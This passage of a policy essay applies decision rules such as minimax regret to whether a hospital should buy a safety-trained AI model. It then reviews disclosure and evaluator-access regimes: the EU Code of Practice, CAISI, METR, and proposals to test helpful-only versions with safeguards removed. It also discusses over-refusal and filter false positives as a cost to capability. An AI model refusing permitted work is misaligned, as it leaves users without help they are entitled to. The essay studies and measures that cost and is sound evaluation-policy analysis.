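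A range of 0 to 20 points includes values on both sides of 5, so the hospital needs a rule for deciding. One such rule is minimax regret. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have. Under this rule, the hospital picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

The hospital wastes the equivalent of 5 points if it buys and safety training had not reduced capability. It misses a net gain of 15 points if it declines and safety training had reduced capability by 20 points.

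| Range of the cost | Largest regret from buying | Largest regret from declining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 points | 5 | 15 | Buy |
| 0 to 8 points | 5 | 3 | Decline |

The decision depends on whether the hospital accepts that safety training affected the score only through refusals, so that assumption is the one to investigate before signing. A hospital that trusted the exact figure of 7 points would buy, expecting a net gain of 2 points.

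Other rules can give other answers. Maximin considers only the worst result of each option, so the hospital would decline even with the range of 0 to 20, because buying could leave it with the same accuracy and less money. A hospital that treats every value from 0 to 20 as equally likely would expect to recover 10 points, and would buy. Manski considers each of these rules reasonable, but none can guarantee the best choice.

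A group of hospitals paying separately for each site could also buy for only some of them. Manski shows that minimax regret then favors doing so. With regrets of 15 and 5, the group would buy for 15 / (15 + 5), or 75%, of its sites. Its average regret per site would then be at most 3.75 points, which it would reach if the true capability cost was either 0 or 20 points.

A standard hypothesis test would serve the hospital badly. Manski criticizes medical research for using such tests, which keep the existing treatment unless the data reject the assumption that a new one is no better, however serious a mistake would be. Here the starting assumption would be that safety training did not reduce capability. The deployed model's score can never reject that assumption, so the hospital would never buy, even when it stood to lose far more by declining.

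### Which disclosures would help most

The comparison model's score would narrow the range to a single figure, apart from sampling error, but the developer would have to train that model first. The next best evidence is the score of a helpful-only version made from the same checkpoint as the deployed model. If that version scored 83% on the medicines test, and the developer could show that this was within 2 points of the comparison model's score, the range would shrink from 0–20 points to 1–5.

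Scores from checkpoints after each stage of training would help less, because each stage teaches much besides safety. They would be more useful if the developer also disclosed which stages contained safety data and how much.

False-positive rates, which show how often filters block harmless requests, would mainly help specialists, and only if developers published them for each field. They would narrow the range for safety training's effect on capability only on tests where the filters had blocked some questions.

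Bowen and colleagues propose that developers report results from before and after safety measures. Developers would give full results and methods to approved government bodies, which would publish summaries. Government agencies concerned with AI safety would also get access to the models without safety measures. At a minimum, the public would learn whether each model had crossed certain capability thresholds.

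The proposal is about dangerous capabilities, and thresholds would do little to measure the capability cost. If the public learned only that the invented model would score above 75% without safety training, the cost could still be anything from −5 to 20 points. But a developer that has prepared both versions for tests of dangerous capabilities could also run them on ordinary tests and publish both scores.

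Bowen and colleagues also discuss the objection that one set of results is enough. If a model without safety measures can't do anything dangerous, or if the released model reliably refuses, a developer can already argue that the release is safe. They reply that having both sets helps people plan for more capable models and for failures of the safeguards.

### What evaluators can currently see

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most detailed terms. Signing is voluntary, and the safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, which includes, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safety measures, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". A company that never made a helpful-only version therefore has none to provide. The code gives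 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report comparing the model's risks when safety measures are in place with its risks when its abilities are fully drawn out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcement on August 2, 2026, including by demanding access to models.

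These terms cover evaluations of systemic risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and don't require anyone to measure over-refusal or lost capability. The code's introduction recognizes the value of reducing biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but evaluators have no right to the scores that would show whether a company had done this.

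The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements with developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards, so it often has the kind of stand-in that outsiders lack. But it uses these models to study national security risks, and it does some of this work in classified settings.

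METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers work by METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had more direct access to non-public information than in earlier projects, and more control over what it published. Its work concerns what models can do on their own and the risks of using them inside AI companies, rather than the capability lost to safety training.

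Developers have several reasons for withholding access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. Leaked details of the filters would help attackers, and the probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal trade secrets such as the model's size. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising evaluators takes staff time and can delay a release, which may be why outside testers had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bowen and colleagues add that creating a helpful-only version just for testing is a security risk.

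Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a staff member who coordinates the work. They also class access to helpful-only models and training checkpoints as black-box, the shallowest kind available before release, because evaluators only send prompts and read the answers. The model's weights can stay on the company's servers.

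The security objections are even weaker when a developer itself runs an ordinary test on medicines or mathematics and publishes the scores with and without refusal training. Readers would have to trust the developer's figures, but a government tester that already has both versions of the model could check them by running the same test.
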